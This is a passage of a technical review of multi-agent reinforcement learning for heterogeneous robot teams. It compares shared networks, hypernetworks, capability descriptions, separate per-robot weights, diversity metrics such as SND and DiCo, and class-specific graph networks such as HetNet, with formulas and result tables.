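Tessera and colleagues attribute the index's weakness to conflicting gradients. Suppose robots 1 and 2 receive the same observation, but robot 1 should go left and robot 2 right. Their updates push the weights that process the observation in opposite directions. Tessera and colleagues measured this conflict by the cosine of the angle between two agents' gradients, which is −1 when the gradients are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was negative when the network received both the index and the observation.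 It was close to zero when the network received only the index, and that network scored higher at every team size even though it had no information about the agents' observations.

Bettini and colleagues cite a finding by Christianos and colleagues that the index works less well as the number of roles grows, and that this is not because the network is too small.

### Generating each agent's weights

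HyperMARL avoids the conflict with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork h takes only a vector eᵢ that identifies agent i and outputs θᵢ = h(eᵢ; ψ), the weights of that agent's policy. The agent then applies this policy to its observation. All agents share the hypernetwork's weights ψ.

In the simplest version, θᵢ is row i of a learned matrix W plus a shared vector b. For example, if each policy had a single weight, the rows of W were 2 and −3, and b were 1, agent 1's weight would be 3 and agent 2's would be −2. Without b, this is the same as training separate networks. A deeper version also learns the vectors that identify the agents. Its total number of weights hardly grows as agents are added, but for a few agents it needs more weights than separate networks would.

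The gradient for the shared weights is

∇J(ψ) = Σᵢ (∂θᵢ/∂ψ) · Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i's own weights, averaged over the batch. The observations enter only through Zᵢ and the agent's identity only through ∂θᵢ/∂ψ, so noise averages out within each agent's experience before the agents' contributions combine. When Tessera and colleagues also fed the observation to the hypernetwork, performance fell in both tasks where they tried it.

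One of their tests has up to 30 agents, each of which must go to the landmark of its own colour but cannot observe any agent's colour. The team must learn one role per colour. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Team | Separate networks | Shared with index | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 roles | −217 | −228 | −191 |
| 30 agents, 3 roles | −415 | −430 | −398 |
| 30 agents, 5 equal roles | −403 | −835 | −418 |
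| 30 agents, 5 unequal roles | −411 | −781 | −390 |

The index worked with three roles but did badly with five, which fits Christianos and colleagues' finding. HyperMARL performed close to or better than separate networks. In a task where 17 agents jointly control one simulated humanoid body, it was the only method with a shared policy that learned stably. It also matched plain sharing in video-game battles where the units should act alike, so it does not force agents to differ.

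### Describing robots by what they can do

A robot's index is meaningless to the network if that robot was not in the training team. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) replaces the index with numbers that describe the robot, such as its sensing radius or how much it can carry. This is the strongest argument for sharing a network, because a new robot needs only a new description.

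One study compared five versions of a shared policy. Two gave the policy each robot's index, one with graph messages and one without. The other three gave it each robot's capabilities, either without messages, with messages that carried only observations, or with messages that carried observations and capabilities. All five were trained with PPO, using a critic that had information about the whole team, on five teams of four robots, with the team changing every ten episodes.

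The robots had two tasks. In the transport task, they carried lumber and concrete to a building site until they met a quota for each material. Each robot had its own capacity for lumber and for concrete. In the sensor-network task, robots with sensing radii of 0.2 to 0.6 metres had to connect their areas of coverage with as little overlap as possible.

On the training teams, policies given each robot's index did about as well as policies given its capabilities. Howell and colleagues then built 100 new teams of three, four and five robots from the same individual robots, so that each could keep its index. On these teams, the policies with capabilities beat those with an index on both tasks. The advantage held for teams of 8, 10 and 15 robots in the transport task. Howell and colleagues suggest that the index policies had overfitted to the link between particular robots and particular behaviour.

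Capability-based policies also worked with robots absent from training, where the index versions could not run. However, the new robots' sensing radii came from the same range as the training radii, 0.2 to 0.6 metres, so this did not test whether the policies work outside that range.

Whether robots should communicate their capabilities depended on the task. In the sensor network, the areas of two robots with radii of 0.3 and 0.5 metres touch when the robots stand 0.8 metres apart. The pair gets a reward of −0.04 at 0.7 metres, where the areas overlap, and −0.16 at 0.9 metres, where there is a gap. A robot that knows only its own radius of 0.3 can't tell where between 0.5 and 0.9 metres away it should stand, because its neighbour's radius could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Policies that communicated capabilities did best on this task, and the policy without messages did poorly even on the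 training teams.

In the transport task, every robot observes the quotas and how much the team has delivered, so it needs to know little else besides its own capacity. Policies that used capabilities but exchanged no messages took the fewest steps in this task on new combinations of robots seen in training.

The sensor-network policies also ran on physical robots in teams of three and four. Both graph versions that used capabilities built the sensor network, while the version without messages repeatedly triggered the test site's collision-prevention system. All the experiments linked every robot to every other and described each robot by only one or two numbers, so they don't show how well information about capabilities spreads through a sparse communication graph.

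### Hypernetworks that take capabilities

Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, combine the two ideas. Their hypernetwork receives a robot's observation, its capabilities and its teammates' capabilities, and at every time step it generates the weights of the layers that choose the robot's action. They tested it on capabilities outside the training range. In a firefighting task, for example, the training robots had water capacities of 0.1 to 0.3 and accelerations of 1 to 3, while test robots had capacities of up to 0.5 and accelerations as low as 0.56. With multi-agent PPO, the average success rates over ten training runs were:

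| Shared policy | Firefighting, training teams | Firefighting, new robots | Mining, training teams | Mining, new robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 21% | 15% | 61% | 43% |
| Capabilities added to the input | 71% | 43% | 100% | 74% |
| CASH | 71% | 68% | 98% | 83% |

CASH and the version with capabilities added to its input did about equally well on training teams, so the hypernetwork's benefit appeared only with new robots. CASH also used 60 to 80% fewer trained weights. But in the mining task with 12 robots, it succeeded with new robots in 71% of episodes, compared with 88% for the other version with capabilities and 90% for the version without them.

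Fu and colleagues also cut one randomly chosen robot's capability by 75% halfway through an episode. In a transport task, CASH's reward fell from 14.8 to 11.7, while the reward of the policy that takes capabilities as input fell from 12.9 to 9.8. They credit CASH with adapting better, but both policies lost about 3.1 points, and CASH had started ahead.

CASH feeds observations to its hypernetwork, a design that worsened HyperMARL's performance. Fu and colleagues found that CASH needed layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, to train stably. This may explain why the design hurt HyperMARL but not CASH, though neither group tested the other's method.

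A robot's capabilities can also depend on what it is currently doing. At the same position and speed, a robot with omnidirectional wheels can sidestep but a car-like one can't. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes how far each robot could change its velocity in every direction within a short time, and compresses the result into 18 numbers. These are stored in the robot's node in the graph, and message passing shares them with its neighbours. The policy learns by imitating a controller that solves for safe actions, not by policy gradient.

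Kim and colleagues trained their method on eight robots of four kinds. When they tested it with 128 robots of the same kinds, 95.2% reached their goals without a collision, and simply labeling each robot by kind worked about as well. But when they left car-like robots out of training, the two label-based methods trailed theirs on those robots by about 33 percentage points in success and 42 in safety. A fixed description of each robot's possible velocities, which ignored its current state, did better than the labels but still trailed by 15 and 23 points with 128 robots. This confirms Howell and colleagues' finding on a harder test, because the new robots moved in ways that none of the training robots did.

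### Changing roles during a task

Robots may also need to swap roles partway through a task and hold the new roles long enough to finish it. The corridor robots failed to hold their new roles. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) assign roles only when a listed event occurs, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out. A hypernetwork then generates a small correction to the last layer of the shared policy for each agent, and the correction stays fixed until the next event.

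The action output is

z = Wφ + α D C φ

where φ is the vector from the earlier layers, W holds the shared weights, and D and C are two thin matrices from the hypernetwork. The number α scales the corrections so that behaviours differ on average by an amount the designer chooses. If the unscaled corrections differ by 0.5 and the target is 1, α is 2. Performance was stable over roughly a hundredfold range of targets.

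Büchi and colleagues compared their method with HyperMARL, CASH, plain sharing and DiCo, which adds a separate correction for each agent. Their method completed at least 95% of each of four simulated tasks. On a football task, the other methods all scored close to zero. On Dispersion, where agents spread out to reach separate targets, DiCo completed about 80% and CASH about 50%, while HyperMARL and plain sharing did very poorly. Tessera and colleagues, however, found that HyperMARL matched separate networks on Dispersion. Agents in their study chose from a fixed set of moves, while those in Büchi and colleagues' study had continuous actions, which might explain some of the difference in HyperMARL's results.

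They also designed a task that requires agents to change roles. One agent holds down a plate to keep a door open for its teammates, and a teammate then holds down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow. Only their method solved it. When the hypernetwork assigned roles only once, at the start, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door.

The designer must list the events in advance. The hypernetwork needs every agent's observations whenever an event occurs, so a team of robots with short-range radios could not run it as it stands.

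## What changes when every agent has its own network?

An index, a list of capabilities or a hypernetwork lets one shared network treat agents differently. HetGPPO takes a more direct approach and removes parameter sharing from GPPO. Each robot's network has the same layers but its own weights, which can diverge during training.

### Separate weights, connected gradients

GPPO's message-passing formula gains subscripts and is otherwise unchanged:

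hᵢ = ψᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ φᵢ(zⱼ ‖ eᵢⱼ), summing over all j in N(i), where zⱼ = ωⱼ(oⱼ)

Robot j's encoder ωⱼ turns its observation into the vector it sends. Robot i's message function φᵢ processes that vector, and robot i's decoders turn the result hᵢ into an action and a critic's prediction.

Each message therefore passes through the weights of two robots, the sender and the receiver, and gradients flow back through both. Robot i's PPO objective trains its own layers and the encoder of every neighbour that sent it a message. A robot's layers other than the encoder learn only from its own objective.

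GPPO's critic needs only messages from neighbours, so once agents no longer have to keep their weights identical, training needs no central computer. However, Bettini and colleagues trained HetGPPO in a simulator and put only the finished policies on robots, so they did not demonstrate decentralised training on separate machines.

### The lost symmetry

Separate weights break permutation equivariance. For example, two robots might each observe one number, encode it by multiplying it by a weight, and add half of the other's encoded number to their own. The weight is 1 for both robots if they share an encoder, but 1 for robot 1 and 3 for robot 2 if they have separate encoders.

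| Observations of robots 1 and 2 | Outputs, shared encoder | Outputs, separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 2.5 | 4 and 6.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.5 and 2 | 3.5 and 4 |

When two agents swap observations, a shared network swaps their outputs, so learning one case also covers the other. Separate networks produce two new outputs, and training has to get both cases right. Bettini and colleagues identify this as the main drawback of HetGPPO. The team must learn an output for every ordering of its members (3,628,800 for ten agents), which can require more samples and weaken generalisation.

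That number is an upper limit, and the actual figure comes closest to it when any robot can end up in any situation. In the warehouse search, if the robots start in random cells, any of the ten may find the beacon, so each network must separately learn how to act as the finder and as a distant teammate. If robots keep fixed places, as traffic lights do, most orderings never occur and the team loses little. If two robots should respond differently to the same input, as in the two-mass task, equivariance itself is the obstacle. HetGPPO's tests used pairs of robots, which have only two orderings, so they provide almost no evidence about this loss.

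Each robot's weights still fit any number of neighbours, but an eleventh robot would arrive without a network.

### More weights, less experience for each

Ten robots with separate networks train ten times as many weights as ten robots sharing one network, although each robot still stores only one. Each network learns from one robot's experience instead of ten robots', plus whatever reaches its encoder from neighbours.

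*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) compared shared and separate weights on a task that didn't require agents to differ, in which simulated robots all headed for the same goal. Trained with independent PPO and no messages, both versions reached the same reward, but the one with shared weights got there considerably faster.

### Two robots joined by a bar

The case for accepting this drawback rests largely on two experiments in which a pair of robots joined by a rigid bar had to pass through a wall.

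The first is the task with robots of different sizes and a large and a small gap. GPPO never solved it because the observations did not show the robots' sizes. The positions and order of the gaps and the starting order of the robots changed from episode to episode. Each robot observed and sent its velocity and its position relative to both gaps and the goal. The shared reward encouraged the pair to approach with the bar parallel to the wall and then reach a target position on the far side, and it penalised collisions. Over four training runs, HetGPPO learned to send each robot through the gap that fitted it.

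GPPO might also have succeeded if each robot's observation had included its size, as the capability-based policies of Howell and colleagues suggest, but Bettini and colleagues did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that the policy needs some way to tell the robots apart. Separate weights provide one without anyone having to specify the relevant difference.

The second experiment used identical robots and a single gap, but the bar carried an off-centre load. The load affected how each robot moved, so a shared network could work out the roles from the velocities. Without noise, both models solved the task. Bettini and colleagues then trained them at seven levels of observation noise, with five runs per level and 1,000 iterations of 200 episodes per run. With noise of 0.2, HetGPPO succeeded in more than 80% of episodes and GPPO in fewer than 40%.

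*System Neural Diversity* later repeated the task with noise added only after training, at ten levels up to 2, and the separate networks were again more robust. The caveat from the corridor also applies here, because the shared network had neither an index nor a memory.

### Rewarding predictable neighbours

*Enhancing Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Cooperation in Decentralized MARL via GNN-driven Intrinsic Rewards* (Monon, Barua and Khan, 2025) builds on HetGPPO for tasks where the environment seldom gives a reward. Its method, CoHet, adds an intrinsic reward that the agents compute for themselves.

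Each robot trains a dynamics model f, a small network that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. Robot i's neighbours apply their own models to robot i's observation and action. Robot i then pays a penalty if its next observation, oᵢ′, differs from their predictions:

total reward = environment's reward − β Σ wⱼ |oᵢ′ − fⱼ(oᵢ, aᵢ)|

The sum covers neighbours that stay in range for both steps, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The weights wⱼ are inversely proportional to distance and add up to 1. Neighbours 1 and 3 metres away have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so if their predictions are off by 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. In a second version, each robot uses only its own model.

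A penalty for being unpredictable sounds risky in a mixed team. A slow robot's model will mispredict a fast robot, and the penalty could then push the fast one to act slowly. Monon and colleagues acknowledge that differing models make agreement harder. In four of their six tasks, though, the version with neighbours' predictions ended training with a smaller penalty than the version with the robot's own. The rewards after 200,000 steps were:

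| Task | HetGPPO | Independent PPO | CoHet, neighbours' models | CoHet, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking | −0.49 | −0.73 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Navigation | 0.75 | 2.93 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Pushing a package | 0.96 | 7.92 | 5.27 | 5.13 |
| Sampling an area | 17.81 | 26.13 | 34.86 | 31.75 |
| Spread | −701.15 | −528.98 | −477.73 | −390.18 |
| Passage with off-centre load | −55.10 | −112.47 | −2.73 | −9.11 |

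CoHet beat HetGPPO on every task. Monon and colleagues report an average gain of a factor of 3.19, but this ratio means little because many of the scores are negative.

The first two columns show that independent PPO, which also gave each agent its own network but had no messages, did better than HetGPPO on four of the six tasks. Robots with separate encoders have to learn to interpret one another's vectors, and early in training this may slow them more than the messages help. The test ran for only 200,000 steps, or about 1,000 episodes, while Bettini and colleagues used 200,000 episodes per run for the off-centre load, so HetGPPO might have caught up with more training.

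### Measuring how much policies differ

Separate weights allow policies to differ but don't show whether they do, because two networks with very different weights can produce the same behaviour. System Neural Diversity (SND) compares the outputs instead. It takes observations recorded while the team runs, passes each one to every agent's policy, and measures the distance between the resulting action distributions. For policies that output a mean μ and a spread σ, the distance for one observation is

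W₂ = √( |μᵢ − μⱼ|² + |σᵢ − σⱼ|² )

If one robot's mean is 0.8 with a spread of 0.2, and another's is −0.4 with a spread of 0.7, the distance is √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.3. Averaging this over the observations gives the distance between two agents, and averaging that over all pairs gives SND. An SND of zero means every agent would do the same thing in the same position.

SND is an average, so it doesn't change when a team gains an agent that differs from the others as much as they differ from one another. Bettini and colleagues checked this with robots that each had their own goal. SND was 1.51 with two robots and 1.43 with eight, while hierarchic social entropy, an older measure from robotics, rose from 1.51 to 5.21. SND falls when agents duplicate one another. When two goals were split evenly among the team, it was 1.49 with two robots, 0.98 with four, and 0.81 with eight.

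SND also revealed a difference that did not show up in the reward. In a flocking task, a robot with a wind-deflecting shape and a plain one had to fly north together. Training began without wind, and the robots kept their starting formation under both the shared and the separate networks. When wind was added, the separate networks gradually learned to put the deflecting robot in front, but the shared network did not. After the wind stopped, the two models again earned the same reward, but the SND of the separate networks stayed higher because their robots had kept the sheltering formation. When the wind returned, the separate networks earned the full reward at once.

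Bettini and colleagues also recommend sharing weights in the next run if separately trained policies end up with an SND near zero. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates a similar idea by measuring distances between agents during training and periodically regrouping those that share weights.

SND requires all agents to have the same observation and action spaces, so it can't compare a drone with a wheeled robot without a mapping between the two. It also averages over every pair of agents, and a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so *Graph-SND* (2026) averages over a sparse set of pairs instead. Büchi and colleagues object more fundamentally that SND compares agents by their identity. They construct a case in which the policies are identical by SND's measure although the team behaves diversely throughout the run. Their alternative measures distances between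 the behaviours in use, regardless of which agent performs them.

### Setting the amount of difference

Once diversity is a number, a designer can fix it. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DiCo, which writes each policy as a shared part plus an individual deviation:

πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (SND_target / SND_dev) · δᵢ(o)

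Here δᵢ is agent i's deviation and SND_dev is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. The shared part cancels when we subtract one agent's policy from another's, so the distance between them depends only on the scaled deviations. Multiplying every deviation by SND_target / SND_dev multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the team's SND equals SND_target. DiCo therefore needs no extra reward term. In practice, it estimates SND_dev from each training batch and smooths the estimate over time.

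The ideal SND can be calculated for a rowing task in which four agents, two on each side of a boat, turn it by applying forces between −1 and 1. They observe the boat's heading but not which side they are on. The best plan is for the two sides to push at opposite extremes, a distance of 2, while agents on the same side act alike. Four of the six pairs sit on opposite sides, so the ideal SND is 4 × 2 / 6, about 1.33. In the *System Neural Diversity* experiments, DiCo with that target learned best. Policies left to diverge freely reached a similar SND but took longer, and targets of 0.5 and 2 did worse. A shared network with an agent index also converged to a poorer result. The passage experiments did not include this comparison.

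DiCo also showed a weakness of only giving agents separate weights. In a game of tag with two chasers, policies that were free to diverge reached an SND of only 0.3 and did barely better than identical ones, because both chasers ran straight at the target. Forcing the SND to 0.6 almost doubled the reward, and the chasers learned to cut off escape routes.

Letting agents' policies differ freely can also hurt learning. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained simulated footballers against hand-written opponents. Their five-a-side model kept one shared graph network for communication and applied DiCo to the layer after it. When players could not kick, teams with controlled diversity scored about 1 (scoring in every match), and one of their players became a goalkeeper. Teams of identical players averaged 0.75.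 The best diverse and identical teams from this setting then played each other 10,000 times, and the diverse team won 50.6% of the matches, with draws possible. When players could also kick, freely diverging policies became extremely diverse and failed to learn the task. These results come from three training runs per setting.

These findings qualify the HetGPPO paper's remark that training by itself makes policies about as different as the task requires. That was true when all robots headed for one goal, but policies stayed too similar in tag and drifted too far apart in five-a-side with kicking. The comparison isn't exact, because the freely diverging policies in the DiCo studies still had a shared part and HetGPPO's have none.

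DiCo's main drawback is that somebody has to choose the target. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) tunes it during training with a method called ADiCo, which adds a small, slow sine wave to the target and measures the team's return. The target rises if the return tends to be higher when the wave is up, and falls if the return tends to be lower.

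The ADiCo experiments used three agents and five training runs per setting. The target settled at an SND of about 1.2 to 1.3 when each agent had its own goal, near 0.8 with two goals, and near zero with one. On a task where the agents balance a package on a platform, the target stayed low. The SND of freely diverging policies climbed on that task as their reward fell, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest package. ADiCo matched the best fixed target in a single run of 12 million frames, while trying all nine candidate targets took 108 million. It can still get stuck at a local optimum, and the return also changes as the policies learn, which makes it a less reliable guide for setting the target.

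### When do differences pay?

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) argue in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* that the gain from diversity depends on the shape of the reward. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer function combines the scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward when agents can divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when all must divide it in the same way.

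Suppose four robots must cover four goals, one robot is enough for each, and the team's reward is the score of its worst-covered goal. The inner function is then the maximum and the outer one the minimum. Robots that specialise score 1 on every goal and earn 1. Robots that must act alike can do no better than give each goal a quarter of their effort, which earns 0.25. The gain is 0.75. For other combinations, with four robots and four tasks, it is:

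| Team reward | Task score: lowest effort | Task score: average effort | Task score: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst task | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average task | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Best task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, diversity can help when a task's score rises as effort becomes more unequal, so that one robot working at full effort scores higher than four working at partial effort. If the score rises as effort evens out, as when every robot must push the same crate, the gain from diversity is exactly zero. Amir and colleagues also trained agents on the nine combinations, and the learned gains matched the theory. In a navigation task where effort meant closeness to a goal, the gain was again positive only in the two cases with a gain in the table.

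Agents can benefit from behaving differently without needing separate networks. When Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network sense one another, the agents learned to split up, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Messages provide the same kind of information, so a good communication graph may reduce the need for separate weights, at least while the readings have little enough noise that agents don't switch roles.

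The theory covers rewards but not the robots' physical constraints. In the passage with two gaps, the robots had to differ because one of them would not fit through the small gap. Amir and colleagues leave open how such constraints combine with the shape of the reward.

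## Can weights be shared within each agent type instead?

If each robot has its own network, each network learns from only that robot's share of the team's experience, while a single shared network needs some clue in its input before it can treat a drone and a truck differently. Many teams contain several robots of each of a few types, so their designers can train one set of weights per type and give every robot of that type a copy. A truck may use a drone's report differently than another drone would, so the network usually processes messages differently for each ordered pair of sender and receiver types, called an edge type. A team of drones and trucks has four edge types: drone to drone, drone to truck, truck to drone and truck to truck.

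### One matrix for each pair of classes

Meneghetti and Bianchi (2020), in *Towards Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, applied this idea to StarCraft II battles, in which units of different types fight as a team. Their network, HMAGQ-Net, gives each class its own encoder, which turns that class's observations into vectors of a standard length. Each class also has its own output network, with one output per action available to it. Between the two sit layers of relational graph convolution:

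vᵢ′ = σ( W₀vᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣvⱼ ), summing over every edge type r and, within it, over the neighbours j that reach i by an edge of that type

Wᵣ is the matrix for edge type r, W₀ multiplies the agent's own vector, and cᵢᵣ is a scaling factor, such as the number of neighbours in that sum.

The number of matrices grows with the square of the number of classes. Three classes give nine edge types, and with vectors of length 96, the nine matrices have 82,944 weights in total. Meneghetti and Bianchi therefore build every Wᵣ as a weighted mixture of a few shared matrices. With two shared matrices, the same layer needs 18,432 weights plus 18 mixing coefficients.

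HMAGQ-Net learns action values rather than using a policy gradient. In battles with two unit types, its two best relational versions earned average rewards of 4.69 and 4.24 per episode. The best version with ordinary attention, which has no matrices for edge types, earned 3.98, and random play earned 2.22. A third relational version earned 3.82, less than three of the four attention versions. The results include no measure of spread between runs, so they are weak evidence that edge types help.

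Later that year, Meneghetti and Bianchi dropped the separate encoders and output networks in *Specializing Communication in Heterogeneous Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information* (2020). They padded shorter observations with zeros, ran one shared network for all classes, and ignored its outputs for actions that a unit can't take. Only the message matrices still depended on class, and this version trained faster.

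They trained each version five times on five battle maps. On one map with three unit types, the networks with edge types won most often, and attention did worse than no communication at all. On the other four maps, including another with three unit types, the methods won about equally often after a million training steps. Hardly any runs had won on one of those maps, which had two unit types, so they extended training there to six million steps. Apart from one late win by an attention model, only the networks with edge types learned to win. Class-specific messages therefore helped in some mixed teams, while class-specific encoders seemed to hurt more than they helped.

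### How HetNet turns messages into actions

*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Learning Diverse Communication* (Seraj, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced HetNet, which adds attention weights and policy gradients. HetNet is designed for teams in which some robots can sense but not act on what they find, and others can act but have no sensors, so they depend on messages to find anything.

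For a robot i of class c, one time step runs as follows.

1. Preprocess: one small network with memory reads the robot's own state, such as its position, and another reads its sensors. The two results, joined end to end, form the vector hᵢ. An acting robot has only the first network. Each class has its own versions of both.
2. Encode: each neighbour j, of class d, multiplies its vector by its class's encoder matrix E_d and turns the result into a string of bits.
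3. Decode: robot i multiplies the received bits by its own class's decoder matrix D_c.
4. Weigh: robot i computes attention weights separately for each edge type.
5. Merge: it adds the weighted messages to a transformed copy of its own vector.
6. Repeat: the robots go through steps 2 to 5 again in each further layer. The last layer has one output per action of the robot's class, and a softmax turns these outputs into probabilities.

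Written out, with B for the conversion to bits, steps 2 to 5 are

mⱼᵢ = D_c B( E_d hⱼ )

hᵢ′ = σ( W_c hᵢ + Σ_d Σⱼ αⱼᵢ mⱼᵢ ), summing over every class d and over i's neighbours j in that class

and the attention weights come from the scores

sⱼᵢ = LeakyReLU( aᵀ [ W_c hᵢ ‖ W_{d→c} hⱼ ] )

The matrix W_{d→c} belongs to the edge type from class d to class c, and a is a learned vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. A softmax over i's neighbours in class d turns the scores into the weights αⱼᵢ.

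Each edge type has its own softmax, so messages are weighted only against others from the same class. Suppose an acting robot hears from six sensing robots and three other acting robots. The sensing robot that found the target has a score of 4 and all the others have 0. Its weight is 54.6 / (54.6 + 5), about 0.92, compared with 0.87 if all nine shared one softmax. However, a neighbour that is the only one of its class always has a weight of 1, so the network has to learn to make that neighbour's message harmless when it has nothing to report.

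The 2021 design had no encoders or decoders. Each edge type had its own message matrix, so a sensing robot prepared one message for sensing neighbours and another for acting ones. *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming* (Seraj, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula in which the encoder depends only on the sender's class, so a robot can broadcast the same message to all receivers, and each class decodes it in its own way. The attention formula fits this scheme less well because it uses the sender's full vector hⱼ, which a robot that receives only the bits doesn't have.

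The original network had three layers. Each of the first two ran four attention calculations in parallel, each producing 16 numbers, and joined them into a vector of 64. The last layer averaged its four results. In the Predator-Capture-Prey test, the last layer has five outputs for a sensing robot, which can move in four directions or stay, and six for an acting robot, which can also capture.

### Counting the weights

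The largest team in the HetNet experiments had six sensing and four acting robots. If every robot can reach every other, the team has 90 one-way links: 30 between sensing robots, 24 from sensing to acting robots, 24 the other way and 12 between acting robots.

| | All share | Shared by class | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of policy weights | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Kinds of link | 1 | 4 | 90 |
| Robots whose experience trains one set | 10 | 6 or 4 | 1 |
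| Orderings of the team to learn separately | 1 | 210 | 3,628,800 |

The last row follows from permutation equivariance. Here it holds only within a class, so the 10! orderings fall into 10! / (6! × 4!) = 210 groups. Even this figure overstates the difficulty when the classes have different sensors, because an acting robot can never have a sensing robot's observation as its own.

HetNet's two classes use two encoders, two decoders and four attention matrices per layer. Five classes would use five encoders, five decoders and 25 attention matrices per layer. A seventh sensing robot could use the existing sensing weights immediately, but a robot of a third class would have no weights to use. Kim and colleagues found that labels for known kinds of robot failed on a kind left out of training, and that result therefore applies at least as strongly here.

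### Training each class with PPO

Seraj and colleagues first trained HetNet with a plain policy gradient for each class, under the name MAHAC. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, the extended version of their work, replaces it with PPO. The objective for the weights θ_c of class c is

L(θ_c) = (1 / (|B| n_c)) Σ min( ρ Â , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

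where the sum runs over the |B| recorded episodes, the n_c robots of the class and all time steps. (The published formula leaves Â out of the clipped term, surely by mistake.) As in GPPO, the ratio ρ takes account of the messages a robot receives. The objective also includes a small bonus for keeping the actions varied, which encourages exploration.

Dividing by n_c stops a large class from having a larger objective just because it has more members. A larger class still learns from more experience. In the team of ten, each time step provides six samples for the sensing weights and four for the acting weights.

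One critic V, used only in training, receives the full state s and serves all classes. The advantage adds up its prediction errors over the following steps, with a constant λ between 0 and 1 that discounts later errors further:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, an error of 1.5 now and 0.5 one step later gives 1.5 + 0.855 × 0.5, about 1.93.

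In these formulas, the reward is common to the team and the critic receives only the common state, so every robot gets the same advantage at any given step. Even though each class has its own weights, a robot that makes a mistake still gets the same credit as a teammate that makes a good move, as in GPG.

The 2022 paper also tried to separate the credit, comparing one critic for the whole team with one per class and one per robot, each trained on the average return of the robots it covered. The per-class and per-robot critics performed alike, finishing Predator-Capture-Prey in 9.81 steps on average, against 10.01 for the single critic. Seraj and colleagues credit the individual and class-specific rewards for this gain, but it is smaller than the standard error of about 0.4 steps in their main test. Under a common team reward, every class also has the same return, so per-class critics would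 all have the same target to learn. That makes it reasonable that the extended version went back to one critic.

### Results with small teams

In Predator-Capture-Prey, the sensing robots have to find a stationary prey and move to it, and the acting robots, which have no sensors, have to reach it and then take the capture action. FireCommander is harder because each fire spreads to new cells while the old ones still burn. Sensing robots have to discover each burning cell before an acting robot can put it out. Seraj and colleagues also ran ordinary Predator-Prey, in which all the robots are alike.

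They compared HetNet with CommNet, IC3Net, MAGIC and TarMAC. In TarMAC, a receiver uses attention to pick out the messages meant for it. The numbers below are average steps to finish over 50 trials, so lower is better. According to the extended paper, these tests used grids no larger than 5 × 5.

| | Predator-Prey (identical robots) | Predator-Capture-Prey | FireCommander |
|---|---|---|---|
| HetNet | 8.30 | 9.98 | 46.4 |
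| MAGIC | 10.6 | 10.8 | 298.1 |
| CommNet | 8.97 | 11.3 | 292.7 |
| IC3Net | 9.69 | 11.5 | 276.0 |
| TarMAC | 18.4 | 17.0 | 248.1 |

The 2022 abstract gives HetNet's advantage as 8.1% to 434.7%. These figures are how many more steps the next-best method took than HetNet, as a percentage of HetNet's steps. Measured the more usual way, as a percentage of the other method's steps, HetNet took about 8% fewer steps than MAGIC in Predator-Capture-Prey and 81% fewer than TarMAC in FireCommander.

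The result in Predator-Capture-Prey is weak evidence. HetNet's lead over MAGIC is 0.8 steps, and the two averages have standard errors of about 0.4 each. HetNet also beat the next-best method by 7% when all the robots were identical and it had no class-specific weights. Its small lead in the mixed team may have the same cause. Seraj and colleagues also noticed discrepancies when they ran MAGIC's public code, which is odd because two of them had helped to create MAGIC.

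No other method came close to HetNet in FireCommander, though the percentage is large mainly because the others never learned the task. None of those four methods has class-specific weights, so the test supports modelling the classes in some way. It doesn't show that separate weights are needed, because Seraj and colleagues did not test HetNet with one padded network and a class label, an approach that had worked well in StarCraft. They also did not test it with a network per robot.

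The extended paper repeats the comparison using PPO. In its small setting, two sensing robots and one acting robot work on a 5 × 5 grid. The sensing robots see only their own cell in Predator-Capture-Prey, and also the eight cells around it in FireCommander. The researchers trained the other methods with both a shared team reward and individual rewards, gave those methods' critics the global state, and evaluated all methods from the same 100 starting positions. HetNet again finished in the fewest steps on both tasks. Part of its advantage may come from the input format, because HetNet used a convolutional network to read its input as a grid, while the other methods received a plain list of numbers.

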